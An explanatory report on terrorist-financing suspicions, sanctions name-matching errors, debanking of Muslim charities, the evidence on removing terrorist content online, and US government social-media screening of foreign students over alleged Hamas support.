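Prosecutors have also accused a San Diego man of raising money through social media, crowdfunding sites and his own charity, then diverting it to Hamas and himself. Traders Union's *U.S. charges San Diego resident with allegedly funneling fundraiser proceeds to Hamas* reports that he allegedly posted Hamas propaganda on at least two accounts. A platform could have connected those posts with his appeals, but it would have needed financial records to learn where the donations went.

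## How reliable are suspicions of terrorist financing?

An exchange that reports the customer who received Valley Winter Relief's bitcoin is reporting a suspicion, and the evidence behind such suspicions varies widely. A sanctions alert shows that a customer's name resembles one on a list, a transaction-monitoring alert shows that payments fit a pattern, and a blockchain trace shows that money moved between addresses. None of these shows what the customer intended or knew, which a prosecutor would have to prove under the United Nations convention.

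Official totals often count suspicions. In October 2023 FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, sent firms an alert about Hamas's finances and gave them a key term to include in any related report. Firms had filed 642 reports containing the term by 28 January 2026, according to the US Treasury's *2026 National Terrorist Financing Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment treats this as a sign that firms still see potential connections to Hamas. Several reports may concern the same customer, and some may concern people with no connection to the group. On the other hand, the total leaves out any Hamas-related payments that firms didn't notice.

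### Money a group received and money that passed through a service

Suppose the Meridian Brigade's treasurer sends $10,000 in cryptocurrency to a currency dealer who handles $2 million a year, mostly for shopkeepers and migrant workers. An investigator who adds up everything the dealer's address received might report that the Brigade moved $2 million. That total would be 200 times too high, even if every step of the trace were correct.

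*Crypto Crime in Context* (Levin, 2023), testimony to the US Congress by a co-founder of the tracing company Chainalysis, distinguishes the money a terrorist group holds from the services that move it. Analysts then have to work out how much of the money passing through a service relates to terrorism, and they cannot do this from the blockchain alone because services pool their customers' funds.

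Blockworks' *Chainalysis calls for nuance when assessing crypto’s role in terror financing* gives Chainalysis's example of an address that had received about $82 million, of which only about $450,000, or 0.5%, came from a wallet with known terrorist links. Chainalysis concluded that the address probably belonged to a service provider. The $450,000 may be too low, because other deposits could have come from unidentified terrorist wallets, but this doesn't justify counting the whole $82 million as terrorist financing.

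A service can still be complicit when most of its business is lawful, and a government may have good grounds to sanction it. In the case against BuyCash, a money-transfer firm in Gaza, the US Treasury cites a report that one account received at least $4 million to support Hamas.

### The Hamas estimates of October 2023

Three days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Wall Street Journal published an estimate that made this distinction a political issue. It reported that wallets connected to Hamas had received about $41 million in cryptocurrency between 2020 and 2023, and wallets connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, as much as $93 million over a similar period. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* (2024) notes that the newspaper relied on two tracing firms and on Israeli seizure orders.

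A week later, 105 members of Congress wrote to the White House and the Treasury asking for official estimates and a plan to stop such funding, Fortune (2023) reported. According to *The Wall Street Journal and Liz Warren double down* (Roberts, 2023), the letter accused cryptocurrency users of sending "over $130 million" to Hamas. That is roughly the sum of the newspaper's two figures, although the larger one concerned Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

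Chainalysis objected that the estimates included unrelated money handled by service providers. Elliptic, the firm behind the $93 million figure, made the same objection and found no evidence that cryptocurrency fundraising had brought in close to that amount. CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023) reports that Elliptic found the most prominent public campaign, run by a pro-Hamas news organisation called Gaza Now, had raised only $21,000 since the attack. That figure covers one campaign over less than three weeks, so it can't replace an estimate that covers several years.

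Elliptic may have contributed to the confusion. One of the newspaper's reporters pointed to a July post in which the firm described Israeli seizures of "crypto wallets worth $94 million linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad". A reader could easily have concluded that the group owned all the money. On 27 October the newspaper corrected a different figure in the article and added context about Elliptic's research.

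Tracing firms work with cryptocurrency businesses and have an interest in the industry's reputation, but the US Treasury later supported their main objection. *Emmer Presses Treasury Undersecretary Nelson on Erroneous Reports of Crypto Terror Financing* (2024), published by Congressman Tom Emmer's office, includes a transcript of a February 2024 hearing. Brian Nelson, the Treasury official responsible for countering terrorist financing, said the published figures described what people had in their wallets, not what went specifically to the two groups. He did not expect the true amount to be very high, but would discuss precise numbers only in a classified setting.

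A month later, a FinCEN report to Congress linked Hamas to almost $165 million in transactions over three years, based on firms' reports of suspicious activity. Protos' *Roughly $165 million in crypto transactions linked to Hamas, report* quotes the Treasury's deputy secretary warning that the findings may have attributed the full value of a customer's transactions to Hamas, including payments in ordinary currency. The total may therefore have repeated the mistake in the October estimates.

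More recent figures from criminal investigations are narrower but better supported. The FBI's estimate of more than $3 million by November 2025, for example, covers only the Hamas network whose wallets it traced, so the group's total could be higher. The US Treasury estimated that in early 2024 Hamas may have been receiving up to $10 million a month through sham charities. The Treasury judges that terrorists still prefer traditional financial services to cryptocurrency.

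Small amounts of money can pay for an attack. According to the US Treasury, an Islamic State branch reportedly sent at least $2,000 in digital assets to the men who attacked Moscow's Crocus Hall in 2024.

### When two names look alike

Banks can't require identical spelling when they screen names, because staff abbreviate names and make typing errors. So they use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are. One common method, Levenshtein distance, counts the letters a computer must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing that number by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity score.

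*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff study, used test names that show how this can go wrong. The table applies the formula to two names a bank might compare with "Mellat Insurance Company", which has 24 characters including spaces.

| Name on the payment | Same company? | Changes needed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
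| Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 11 | 54% |
| Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 5 | 79% |

The wrong company scores higher than the right one. A bank that lowered its threshold far enough to catch the abbreviation would also stop payments to the unrelated company. Software can expand common abbreviations before comparing names, but this causes new errors because an abbreviation such as "St." can mean "street" or "saint".

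Personal names are harder because many people share them. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's customers have exactly the same name as one man on a sanctions list. At most one of them is that man, so at least 1,999 of the matches are wrong even though each scores 100%. The bank needs a date of birth, an address or a passport number to tell them apart, and the list may not include any of these.

Transliteration adds to the number of false matches. Treating Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed as the same Arabic name helps a bank find a sanctioned man who uses a different spelling, but it also matches many more strangers. Allen and Hatfield report that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US sanctions lists. People with names from these languages are therefore especially likely to be matched by mistake.

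### Finsbury Park Mosque and World-Check

A bank can also identify the right customer but be misled by old information. Many banks subscribe to World-Check, a database of people and organisations that may present a risk. World-Check placed Finsbury Park Mosque in north London in its "Terrorism" category.

Abu Hamza, a preacher later convicted of inciting violence and racial hatred, led the mosque until 2003, according to the law firm Brett Wilson (2017). New management then took over, and the media law blog Inforrm (2017) describes the mosque as entirely law-abiding since 2005. The World-Check profile relied on press reports and allegations from before the change in management.

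HSBC withdrew the mosque's banking services in 2014, and several other banks refused it as a customer. The mosque learned of the profile from the BBC on 20 June 2015 and sued for libel in March 2016. In February 2017, Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, admitted in court that its allegation was false, removed it and expressed regret, according to Inforrm's *Statement in Open Court, World-Check database apologises to Mosque over “terrorism” allegation* (2017). The company paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation* (2017).

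Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* attributes the closure to the profile, but according to the more cautious court statement, the mosque inferred that the profile was the cause. Customers in this position often have to guess the reason because they cannot see what the bank read.

After the settlement, between 25 and 30 others who believed they were in the database contacted the mosque's lawyers, according to IBTimes UK (2017), though this does not show how many profiles were wrong. The mosque did not get a public correction until more than two years after it lost its account. Better name matching would not have helped, because World-Check had identified the right mosque.

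### Closed accounts and delayed transfers

Surveys give some idea of how common banking problems are, but not of how many result from suspicions of terrorism. In 2022 the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding (ISPU), a US research organisation, asked people whether they had ever had difficulties with American banks, such as being refused an account, having an account closed or having a payment investigated. The survey covered the general public and included larger, representative samples of Muslims and Jews, according to ISPU's *Banking While Muslim*.

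ISPU's *Crackdown Déjà Vu?* (2024) found that more than 25% of Muslims reported difficulties, compared with 12% of the general public and 14% of Jews. The Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University project on Islamophobia, cites figures from the same research showing that 64% of Muslims and 26% of the public had difficulties with business accounts. These percentages are higher than the overall rates, so they must describe smaller groups, such as people who had business accounts.

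The ISPU survey is more useful than a collection of complaints because it compares groups. However, the answers depend on people's memories, and a bank may have been checking for fraud or missing documents. Only the banks' files could show how often suspected terrorist financing was the reason for a check.

Evidence about British charities is weaker. The Muslim Charities Forum, a membership body, surveyed charities with support from the University of Aberdeen and published the results in January 2025. The Muslim News reports that 68% of respondents had trouble opening accounts, 42% had lost banking services completely and 42% faced significant obstacles in transferring money. Only 19 charities replied, so the percentages represent 13, eight and eight charities. This sample is too small to support Middle East Eye's headline, "UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities",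 which applies the result to Muslim charities in general.

Charities that had lost accounts may have been more willing to answer, but they may also have been less willing. Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025) reports that most charities feared damage to their reputation from being associated with account closures.

Charities of all kinds have trouble with banks. *Charity banking obstacles reach crisis point*, from the British accountants' body ICAEW, cites a Charity Commission survey in which 42% of 2,500 charities reported banking problems. Some common problems, such as poor customer service and delays in changing who can sign for payments, have nothing to do with terrorism. A better study would ask the same questions of Muslim and other charities of similar size that work in the same countries.

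Even a delayed payment can put aid workers in danger. In Devex's *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report*, an aid worker in the Middle East describes local suppliers coming to field offices and demanding payment at gunpoint because banks had held up transfers. If the bank later clears the payment, its records may show only a delay.

### Why banks prefer false alarms

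A missed case can cost a financial firm far more than a false alarm. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay more than $4 billion to settle money laundering and sanctions violations, including its failure to report transactions associated with the Qassam Brigades, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and other terrorist groups. A bank that wrongly closes a small charity's account may lose only the fees from that account.

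The formula for choosing a classifier's threshold also applies to closing accounts. Suppose closing an innocent charity's account costs the bank $500, and keeping an account that finances terrorism costs it $5 million. The bank should then close the account if it thinks the chance of terrorist financing is above 500 ÷ 5,000,500, or about one in 10,000. If the closure also cost the charity $50,000 and the bank had to pay that too, the threshold would rise to about one in 100. Including the harm to victims of an attack would lower it again.

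Banks can point to real abuse of charities. The US Treasury describes a network of non-profit organisations that sends money to Hamas-controlled local charities in Gaza. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Syrian man with diverting $9 million in American aid to armed groups, including the al-Nusra Front. Banks usually cannot see who ultimately receives aid, and they must by law report suspicions before anyone has proved them.

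The law firm White & Case reports that, in FATF evaluations, 69% of 194 jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing and obtaining convictions. It adds that many companies have weaker controls on terrorist financing than on money laundering. Both findings support calls for more screening, but more reports from banks will not help much on their own if police and prosecutors cannot handle the cases they have.

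Weak evidence is a better reason to report customers than to close their accounts. A financial intelligence unit can compare a report with others and take no action if it finds nothing. Closing an account harms the customer immediately, and may push a charity towards cash or informal transfers that authorities find harder to monitor. The US Treasury gives this risk as a reason to keep charities in the regulated financial system.

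In November 2023 the FATF revised Recommendation 8, its standard on non-profit organisations, partly because some governments had applied it too broadly. Under the revised standard, governments should identify which organisations are at risk and take focused, proportionate and risk-based measures, without unduly disrupting legitimate charity. The US Treasury describes its own policy in the same terms and finds that the vast majority of US-based non-profits face little exposure to terrorist financing. However, the standard applies to governments and does not give charities a right to a bank account, so a bank that fears a penalty may still close a charity's account.

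### Can AI reduce the errors?

Companies that sell screening software often claim that older systems produce mostly false alerts. Sayari, one such company, reports in a case study that one bank's analysts spent 90–95% of their time clearing false positives. However, Sayari hoped to replace the system it was describing, and the figure measures analysts' time rather than the share of alerts that were false.

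In their independent Federal Reserve study, Allen and Hatfield tested eight language models on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses, half of them genuine matches. The four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives on average than the best fuzzy-matching method and found about 11% more of the genuine matches. The smaller models cut false positives by 80% and improved detection by the same amount as the larger ones. Newer models may perform better than those tested.

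These are relative improvements, and most alerts could still be wrong. If a bank's old system produced 1,000 false alerts for every genuine match, a 92% reduction would still leave 80. The test also covered only organisations' names and street addresses, from ten Western countries, and GPT-4o wrote the near-matches. The study excluded personal names because evaluating transliterations was beyond its scope, so the results do not show whether language models would help customers whose Arabic names resemble those on a list.

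Language models are also slow. The larger ones took almost half a second per comparison, while the fuzzy methods completed 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using a language model only for uncertain cases. Their system accepts a pair as a match if the fuzzy score is above 98 and rejects it if the score is below 45. This cut the larger models' running time by 45% without reducing accuracy in the test. But if a bank used the same rule for people, two customers with identical names would both match before the language model could compare their dates of birth.

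A language model could help identify stale information by checking when each article in a customer's file was published and whether the organisation's management has changed since. It could also summarise the articles and link to them, so that a bank employee could check the summary. But a summary that left out the dates might make a 15-year-old allegation look current, and other banks might then rely on it.

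The customer may never see the explanation, because many countries forbid banks to tell customers that they have reported them. A guilty customer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. But a bank can often still ask for a date of birth or recent accounts without mentioning a report. A database company could also tell the people and organisations it lists what their profiles contain. This might have allowed Finsbury Park Mosque to correct its profile before it lost its bank account.

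Newsio reported in January 2025 that planned British rules would generally give customers more notice of account closures and require detailed, specific explanations. The Muslim Charities Forum (2025) welcomed the government's measures but still wants charities to have a legal right to an account. If a bank has reported a customer, secrecy rules may prevent it from giving the real reason for closing the account. In other cases, an explanation that identified a mistaken name match or an old newspaper article as the reason would let the customer challenge it.

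## Does removing terrorist content reduce harm?

Removing terrorist content could reduce the amount online, its audience, recruitment and attacks. Researchers have measured the first two effects fairly well, though mostly on one platform at a time. They have only indirect evidence about recruitment, and the best study of violence concerns hate crimes, not terrorism.

Removing content can improve one measure, such as audience size, without improving another, such as recruitment. Suppose the Meridian Brigade's channel has 1,000 followers, ten of whom might one day join the group. If a platform closes the channel and only 100 followers, including those ten, move to a new one, the audience has shrunk by 90% but recruitment has not changed.

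### How much disappeared from Twitter and Telegram

In late 2014, Islamic State's supporters had between 46,000 and 90,000 Twitter accounts. In early 2017, after two years of mass suspensions, *Disrupting Daesh* tracked 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups. Twitter suspended about 65% of the Islamic State accounts within 70 days of their creation, but fewer than 20% of the others. The median Islamic State account had 14 followers, down from 177 in 2014. Islamic State was also losing territory in those years, and may have lost some followers for that reason.

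Supporters adapted by using throwaway accounts. On 3 April 2017, 153 accounts, nearly all run by supporters, posted links to that day's official propaganda. Only 35% were still active at midnight the next day, but by then supporters had opened new accounts for the next batch. Although Twitter had broken up the supporters' community, anyone who looked at the right time could still find the links.

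By then the community had moved to Telegram. Europol and Telegram acted against jihadist channels there in October 2018 and again in November 2019. CREST's *How Telegram disruption impacts jihadist platform migration* compares the two actions using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 channels and groups. The 2018 action had only a modest effect. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019), written between the two actions, argues that earlier removals had left the core network working and mainly inconvenienced outside commentators.

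The second action was followed by a large and lasting fall in jihadist posts. Supporters created 105 new channels afterwards, compared with 12 after the first action. The new channels lasted an average of 14 days, down from 302, but posted about 57 times a day, up from five. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 800 posts over the life of a channel, compared with 1,400 after the first action. CREST attributes the difference to sustained pressure. National authorities also acted against supporters offline in 2019, so the study cannot separate the effect of the removals from that of the policing.

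### Telegram since 2024

Telegram became stricter after French police arrested its chief executive, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. *Remaining and Expanding* (Bolpagni, 2025) reports that Telegram's bans of Islamic State material rose by about 240% between the arrest and June 2025, and that the company deleted 208,689 channels and bots in that period. Telegram reports blocking at least 65,672 "terrorist-related communities" in 2025 and more than 150,000 in the first seven months of 2026. Etidal, a Saudi-based counter-extremism centre that works with Telegram, reports that the two removed 97.6 million items in 2025.

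Like other removal totals, these figures do not show how much remained on the service. Repeating CREST's analysis for the period around August 2024 would show whether channels now close sooner and publish less.

*Australian watchdog files legal action against Telegram* (McGuirk and Graham-McLay, 2026) reports that Australia's online safety regulator sued Telegram in July, alleging that videos of the Christchurch and Buffalo attacks and of Islamic State beheadings stayed up long after the regulator had warned the company. Telegram denies the allegations. Its removal totals do not disprove them, because a company can close 150,000 communities and still leave some of the best-known videos online.

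### What happened to the audience on Facebook

*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied 26,359 people who had viewed or interacted with posts by core members of banned hate organisations. Facebook had removed those members in six operations, each covering several hundred accounts. Because the operations took place on different dates, the study could compare people whose group had just lost its core members with people whose group had not lost them yet.

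Before a removal, audience members saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item less, a fall of roughly 10%. They also saw less hateful content from accounts that Facebook had not removed, so deleting the leaders' posts explains only part of the fall. The effect on what they wrote was smaller.

The groups' most engaged followers viewed and posted more hateful content at first, but within two months they too were viewing and posting less than would have been expected without the removals. The removals might have appeared to backfire in a study that ended after a few weeks or covered only these followers.

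Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Meta, which does not share the individual-level data, so outsiders cannot fully check the analysis. They used Facebook's own classifier to identify hateful content, and they could not see what people did on other services. The organisations they studied were hate groups, and followers of terrorist groups may behave differently.

### The case for removing content early

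Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argue that the time between recruitment and violence has shortened over the past 25 years. People no longer have to search niche forums for propaganda, because terrorist groups bring it to them on popular services. AI lets groups translate it into many languages, and chatbots could tailor it to each person's grievances. A quicker path to violence gives police less time to notice. Cosgrove and colleagues therefore want platforms to limit access to the material, and expect shared hashes to slow its spread and give police more time.

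They cite attackers and plotters in the United States who had interacted with Islamic State media. In Austria, the evidence against a man tried over a planned attack on a Taylor Swift concert included bomb-making instructions from an Islamic State website.

The Austrian case supports removal more strongly than the American ones. Instructions can help someone who already wants to kill, so removing them may reduce the danger even if propaganda persuades nobody. To show that propaganda contributed to the American cases, a researcher would need to know about people who saw the same videos and did nothing violent. If one of a video's 100,000 viewers later plans an attack, a researcher who looks only at that person cannot tell whether the video persuaded them or they sought it out because they were already interested in violence.

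Cosgrove and colleagues accept that radicalisation does not lead directly to violence and that people often need encouragement from someone else before they act for a group. They say removing content is not enough on its own, and want governments to pursue the payment routes, websites and intermediaries that networks depend on.

### Do people simply move elsewhere?

Some groups move to other platforms, but they often lose most of their audience. Britain First, a British far-right group, had 1.8 million Facebook followers before its ban in 2018 and never attracted as many on Gab or Telegram. In 2024, a neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers began moving to another app. It had nearly 1,000 subscribers there when ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* was published.

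Early signs that a group has moved to new platforms can be misleading. Soon after the November 2019 action, the extremism researcher Amarnath Amarasingam reported that Islamic State supporters had firmly established themselves on two other apps, TamTam and Hoop Messenger. ISD later described the move to TamTam as a failure.

Telegram's stricter moderation since 2024 has pushed some Islamic State supporters to try SimpleX Chat, an encrypted app that requires no phone number. Bolpagni found only about 20 distinct channels and chats there in 2025. Users complained that files expired after 48 hours, and in July a pro-Islamic State technology group told supporters to leave because it believed the app exposed users' IP addresses. Many of the SimpleX channels linked back to Telegram.

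Other moves between platforms have succeeded. After the social network Parler, popular with the American far right, went offline in 2021, its users became more active on similar sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* found no significant fall in their total activity. Moving together may have been easier for Parler's users than for followers of a single banned group, because they all lost the whole service at once. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, some banned communities dispersed and others rebuilt their old connections elsewhere.

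For a 2025 book, the political scientist Tamar Mitts tracked 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms. *Whack-a-Mole No More* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025) reports that the groups looked for services that tolerated their content but still had a large audience. When several platforms adopted similarly strict rules, groups found it harder to keep official accounts but still spread material through unofficial ones. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that Mitts judged strictness by counting the types of content each platform's written rules prohibited, and companies often enforce their rules differently. In an interview, Mitts explains that groups organise on small services and keep milder material on large ones to attract newcomers (Wang, 2025, *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*). Removing explicit propaganda from a large platform would therefore not necessarily end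 recruitment there.

### Do bans harden the people who remain?

A community can become more extreme after a ban even if no member's views change. For example, a channel might have 1,000 followers, of whom 100 support violence. If those 100 move to a new app with 25 of the other followers, the share who support violence rises from 10% to 80%, but their number stays the same.

Researchers have to follow the same individuals to find out whether bans change people. *Banned* (Mitts, 2021) identified 2,200 people whom Twitter had suspended and who also had accounts on Gab, a far-right network with almost no moderation. Only 745 of them posted on Gab during the study. Their average hate speech score there was about 17% higher in the 90 days after suspension than before.

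Hate speech was rising across Gab around the time of the 2020 US election. The suspended users' extra increase over 90 days was about 6% relative to Gab users who had kept their Twitter accounts, which is small enough to be due to chance. It was about 11% when the comparison included only users who had posted similar amounts of hate speech beforehand, but the statistical evidence was still weak. The increase was clearer over the first 30 days. These results and the Facebook study both suggest that a ban can anger committed followers for a while, but neither shows that it makes them violent.

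### What investigators lose

In 2025 an informant reported a Hamas appeal on Telegram to the FBI. If Telegram had quickly deleted the appeal, the FBI's investigation might never have begun. Removal can also destroy evidence of war crimes, as it did in Syria. Archiving a channel preserves its posts, but once the channel closes, police can no longer use it to meet the organisers or see who joins.

Supporters who move to private groups are harder to watch. *Disrupting Daesh* notes that police tend to favour removing accounts, while some intelligence professionals want to make more use of social media as a source. None of the studies above counts the plots that police discovered through open channels, so nobody can weigh the loss of that intelligence against the benefit of removal. Individual cases are easier to judge. Police might reasonably ask a platform to leave up a channel with 30 followers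 while they identify its owner, but it would be much harder to justify leaving up bomb-making instructions that 30,000 people can see.

### Evidence on recruitment and violence

*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measure of people leaving a movement. It studied a Reddit forum for people trying to leave the "manosphere", a set of anti-feminist movements. After Reddit banned two large manosphere communities, in 2019 and 2021, activity in the recovery forum rose by 88% and 65% respectively. The number of first-time posters who had previously taken part in manosphere communities rose by 95% and 23%. The study found little evidence of a similar effect when Reddit only hid communities from searches and recommendations.

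The increases suggest that bans led some people to reconsider their views. But a post in a recovery forum does not prove that its author left the movement, and few members of these communities were terrorists.

The most useful evidence on violence comes from a German law, in force since late 2017, that threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared towns where many residents followed the far-right AfD party on Facebook with towns where fewer did. Anti-refugee incidents fell by an additional 1% for each standard deviation more followers per resident. A separate comparison with other countries suggested that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year in Germany.

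The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law probably made attacks harder to coordinate. If so, removals might do less to stop someone who plans an attack alone, the threat that most worries supporters of early removal.

This study would be very hard to repeat for terrorism because attacks are so rare. Suppose a country has ten attacks a year and better moderation prevents two of them. The yearly total would typically vary by about three (√10) by chance. Even if nothing else changed, researchers would need about 17 years of data before the change and 17 after to have a 50% chance of detecting the effect. The lack of proof that removal prevents attacks is therefore weak evidence that it does not.

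### Is scanning proportionate?

Scanning is proportionate if its likely benefits justify the harm to people it wrongly affects and a milder measure would not work as well. The case is strongest for scanning public platforms for copies of attack instructions and terrorist groups' official propaganda. Speed matters because Islamic State's supporters needed only a day to distribute each batch of links, and software can act much faster than reviewers. Twitter reported that 75% of the accounts it suspended for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017 had not yet tweeted. Matching known files also affects less lawful speech than judging new posts, provided that people review matches in news reports and other reuse.

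There is much less evidence for automatically deleting ambiguous posts by ordinary users, such as a photograph of a flag or a message mourning a fighter. In the Facebook operations that reduced hate, human investigators first identified several hundred core members of each organisation. Their success does not show that a classifier would reduce harm by removing thousands of posts from people on the edges of a movement. Wrongful removals, by contrast, are well documented. None of these studies tested scanning private messages, so they cannot justify it.

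A platform that wants to lower its threshold for removing posts could do so in different countries on different dates and have outside researchers compare the results. They could measure how much less propaganda people saw and how many more lawful posts the platform removed. It would still be unclear whether the change had prevented an attack, but the public could judge whether the reduction in propaganda was worth the additional mistakes.

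## What happens when governments use these tools to watch people?

A government that misjudges a person may refuse a visa, open an investigation or make an arrest, often without saying what prompted it, whereas a platform that misjudges a post deletes it, and the author can usually see that it has gone. Suppose a foreign student shares the Meridian Brigade's winter appeal and writes "Does anyone know if this is genuine?" A platform that removed the post by mistake could restore it the next day, but if an immigration officer mistook it for support and cancelled the student's visa, the student might never learn that the post was the reason.

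Judging a person is also harder than judging a post. A moderator compares a post with a written rule, but an analyst has to work out what someone believes or might do from remarks written for friends. Because supporters of terrorist groups are rare, most of the people a tool flags may be innocent.

### How private is a public post?

On one view, public posts carry little privacy, and it would be strange to make an officer ignore a threat that anyone could read. Police don't need a warrant to read a letter in a newspaper or listen to a speech in a park, and a user who wants a smaller audience can usually change an account's settings.

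A common argument is that combining a person's posts reveals more than any one of them. A student might post a photograph from Friday prayers, another of the view from a bedroom window and a third of a friend at a protest. Together, the photographs could reveal the student's religion, address and political contacts. Software can build such profiles for thousands of people from years of posts.

Combining public information can expose what a user has deliberately hidden. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation of the RCMP’s collection of open-source information under Project Wide Awake* (2024) describes a tool called WIST, which the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, once bought. If a Facebook user hid their friends list, WIST searched other people's public lists for that user's name and worked out the hidden list from the results.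 The RCMP told the commissioner that one unit used the tool for a limited time and did not rely on it in any report.

Canadian privacy law reflects part of this objection. Companies generally need consent to collect personal information, with an exception for certain "publicly available" sources. The commissioner accepts that a telephone directory can qualify if people can opt out of it, but has found that social media profiles do not. A company can therefore break the law by collecting and selling information without consent, even if anyone can view it online.

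### Why security services want these powers

The RCMP began Project Wide Awake, its social media monitoring initiative, in 2016, after a review of a 2014 attack that killed three police officers. Members of the public had posted useful information during the attack, but too much for the force to use, and the review recommended better real-time monitoring. The RCMP also uses such tools to find missing people, identify suspects, respond to disasters and detect threats to summits and politicians. The RCMP's *Babel X platform* page adds that open-source work helps it identify and respond to acts of terrorism.

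The argument for letting police read public posts is stronger for lone attackers, who have no group for an informant to join and often make no payment that a bank would notice. A public post may be the only warning. Police also need some reason for suspicion before they can ask a judge for access to private messages, and they often find it in public posts. If they could read a post only after establishing that its author was dangerous, they would miss people they had never heard of. Reading public posts is also less intrusive than tapping a telephone or sending an undercover officer into a mosque.

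Immigration officials also argue that a state may decide which foreigners can enter and stay. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that the government should revoke a visa when it learns facts that would have led it to refuse the visa. He described the campus movement he was targeting as aligned with a group that had murdered civilians and taken hostages. His department also cited the need to protect Jewish students from harassment and violence.

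These arguments are most persuasive when a post contains a threat, names a target or offers help to an armed group, because officers then have something specific to investigate. They give much less support to searching for opinions, because many people share any given opinion about a war and hardly any of them will attack anyone.

### The American search for students who support Hamas

On 6 March 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the State Department was launching a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Senior officials told the news site that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas or other listed groups. According to KSL's *State Department to reportedly use AI to revoke visas of students*, the department did not comment directly on the report. The digital rights group EFF also describes the programme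 but says its full scope is unclear.

The evidence that AI was used comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. They did not identify the model, its threshold or its error rate, so outsiders cannot judge how well it distinguishes support for Hamas from sympathy for Palestinians.

Other parts of the government's effort are well documented. In an executive order of 20 January 2025, the government promised to ensure that foreigners in the country did not "advocate for" or "support" foreign terrorists. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* reports that on 25 March the State Department told consular officers to review student visa applicants' social media. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on sworn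 evidence, of how officials investigated people already in the country.

According to that account, Homeland Security Investigations, part of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests related to Israel, including American citizens. At least 75% of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts checked public sources and wrote reports on 100 to 200 people. The agency referred roughly 10 to 50 of them to the State Department, at most about 1% of the names it received.

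The judge who heard the original testimony found that officials almost always approved action against the people whose names reached them, and that the grounds for passing on a name included any online suggestion that the person was "pro-Hamas", even in Canary Mission's own anonymous articles. Supporters of the investigation could still cite the narrowing as evidence of care. As with the World-Check profile of Finsbury Park Mosque, a powerful institution had relied on a private database that the people listed in it did not control.

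On 6 March 2025, analysts issued a report on Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate student and permanent resident who had been active in protests against Israel's war in Gaza. The report recorded no criminal history and attached news articles, social media posts and a Canary Mission article. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that Khalil could be deported, and agents arrested him at home that evening without notice.

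The government's stated reasons included Khalil's involvement in a protest where people handed out Hamas flyers. The White House said he had distributed such flyers himself. But according to the memo recommending his removal, the Department of Homeland Security had found no grounds for accusing him of material support for terrorism. A federal court ordered his release in June 2025, after he had spent more than three months in detention. The government is still trying to deport him.

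The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows how combining sources can create suspicion. Its main item was a student newspaper article she co-wrote urging the university to recognise a genocide in Gaza and sell its investments in Israeli companies. Analysts added a news story about the university suspending a pro-Palestinian group, reportedly over signs showing weapons. They wrote that this story "ties into" the article, though they could not find pictures of the signs. Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked her visa, and agents arrested her.

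### How a wider definition widens the search

The analysts had no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Peter Hatch, the senior official in charge of them, testified that they looked for indicators, from statements in favour of a terrorist leader to gifts of money, and did not judge whether these amounted to support. The officials who received the reports had no precise test either. The judge found virtually no evidence that anyone had seriously asked whether purely political speech could count as support.

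John Armstrong, the State Department official who wrote the recommendations to Rubio, gave some idea of how far the term could stretch. In court, lawyers asked him whether various statements could be covered:

| Statement | Armstrong's answer |
|---|---|
| Calling for an arms embargo on Israel | "It could be" |
| Calling for limits on military aid to Israel | "In my opinion, yes" |
| Calling Israel an "apartheid state" | It might be, depending on the whole case |
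| Denouncing Zionism | "It could be, yes" |

He was describing what could count, and said officials considered each case as a whole. Even so, legislators might make any of these statements in a debate about foreign policy.

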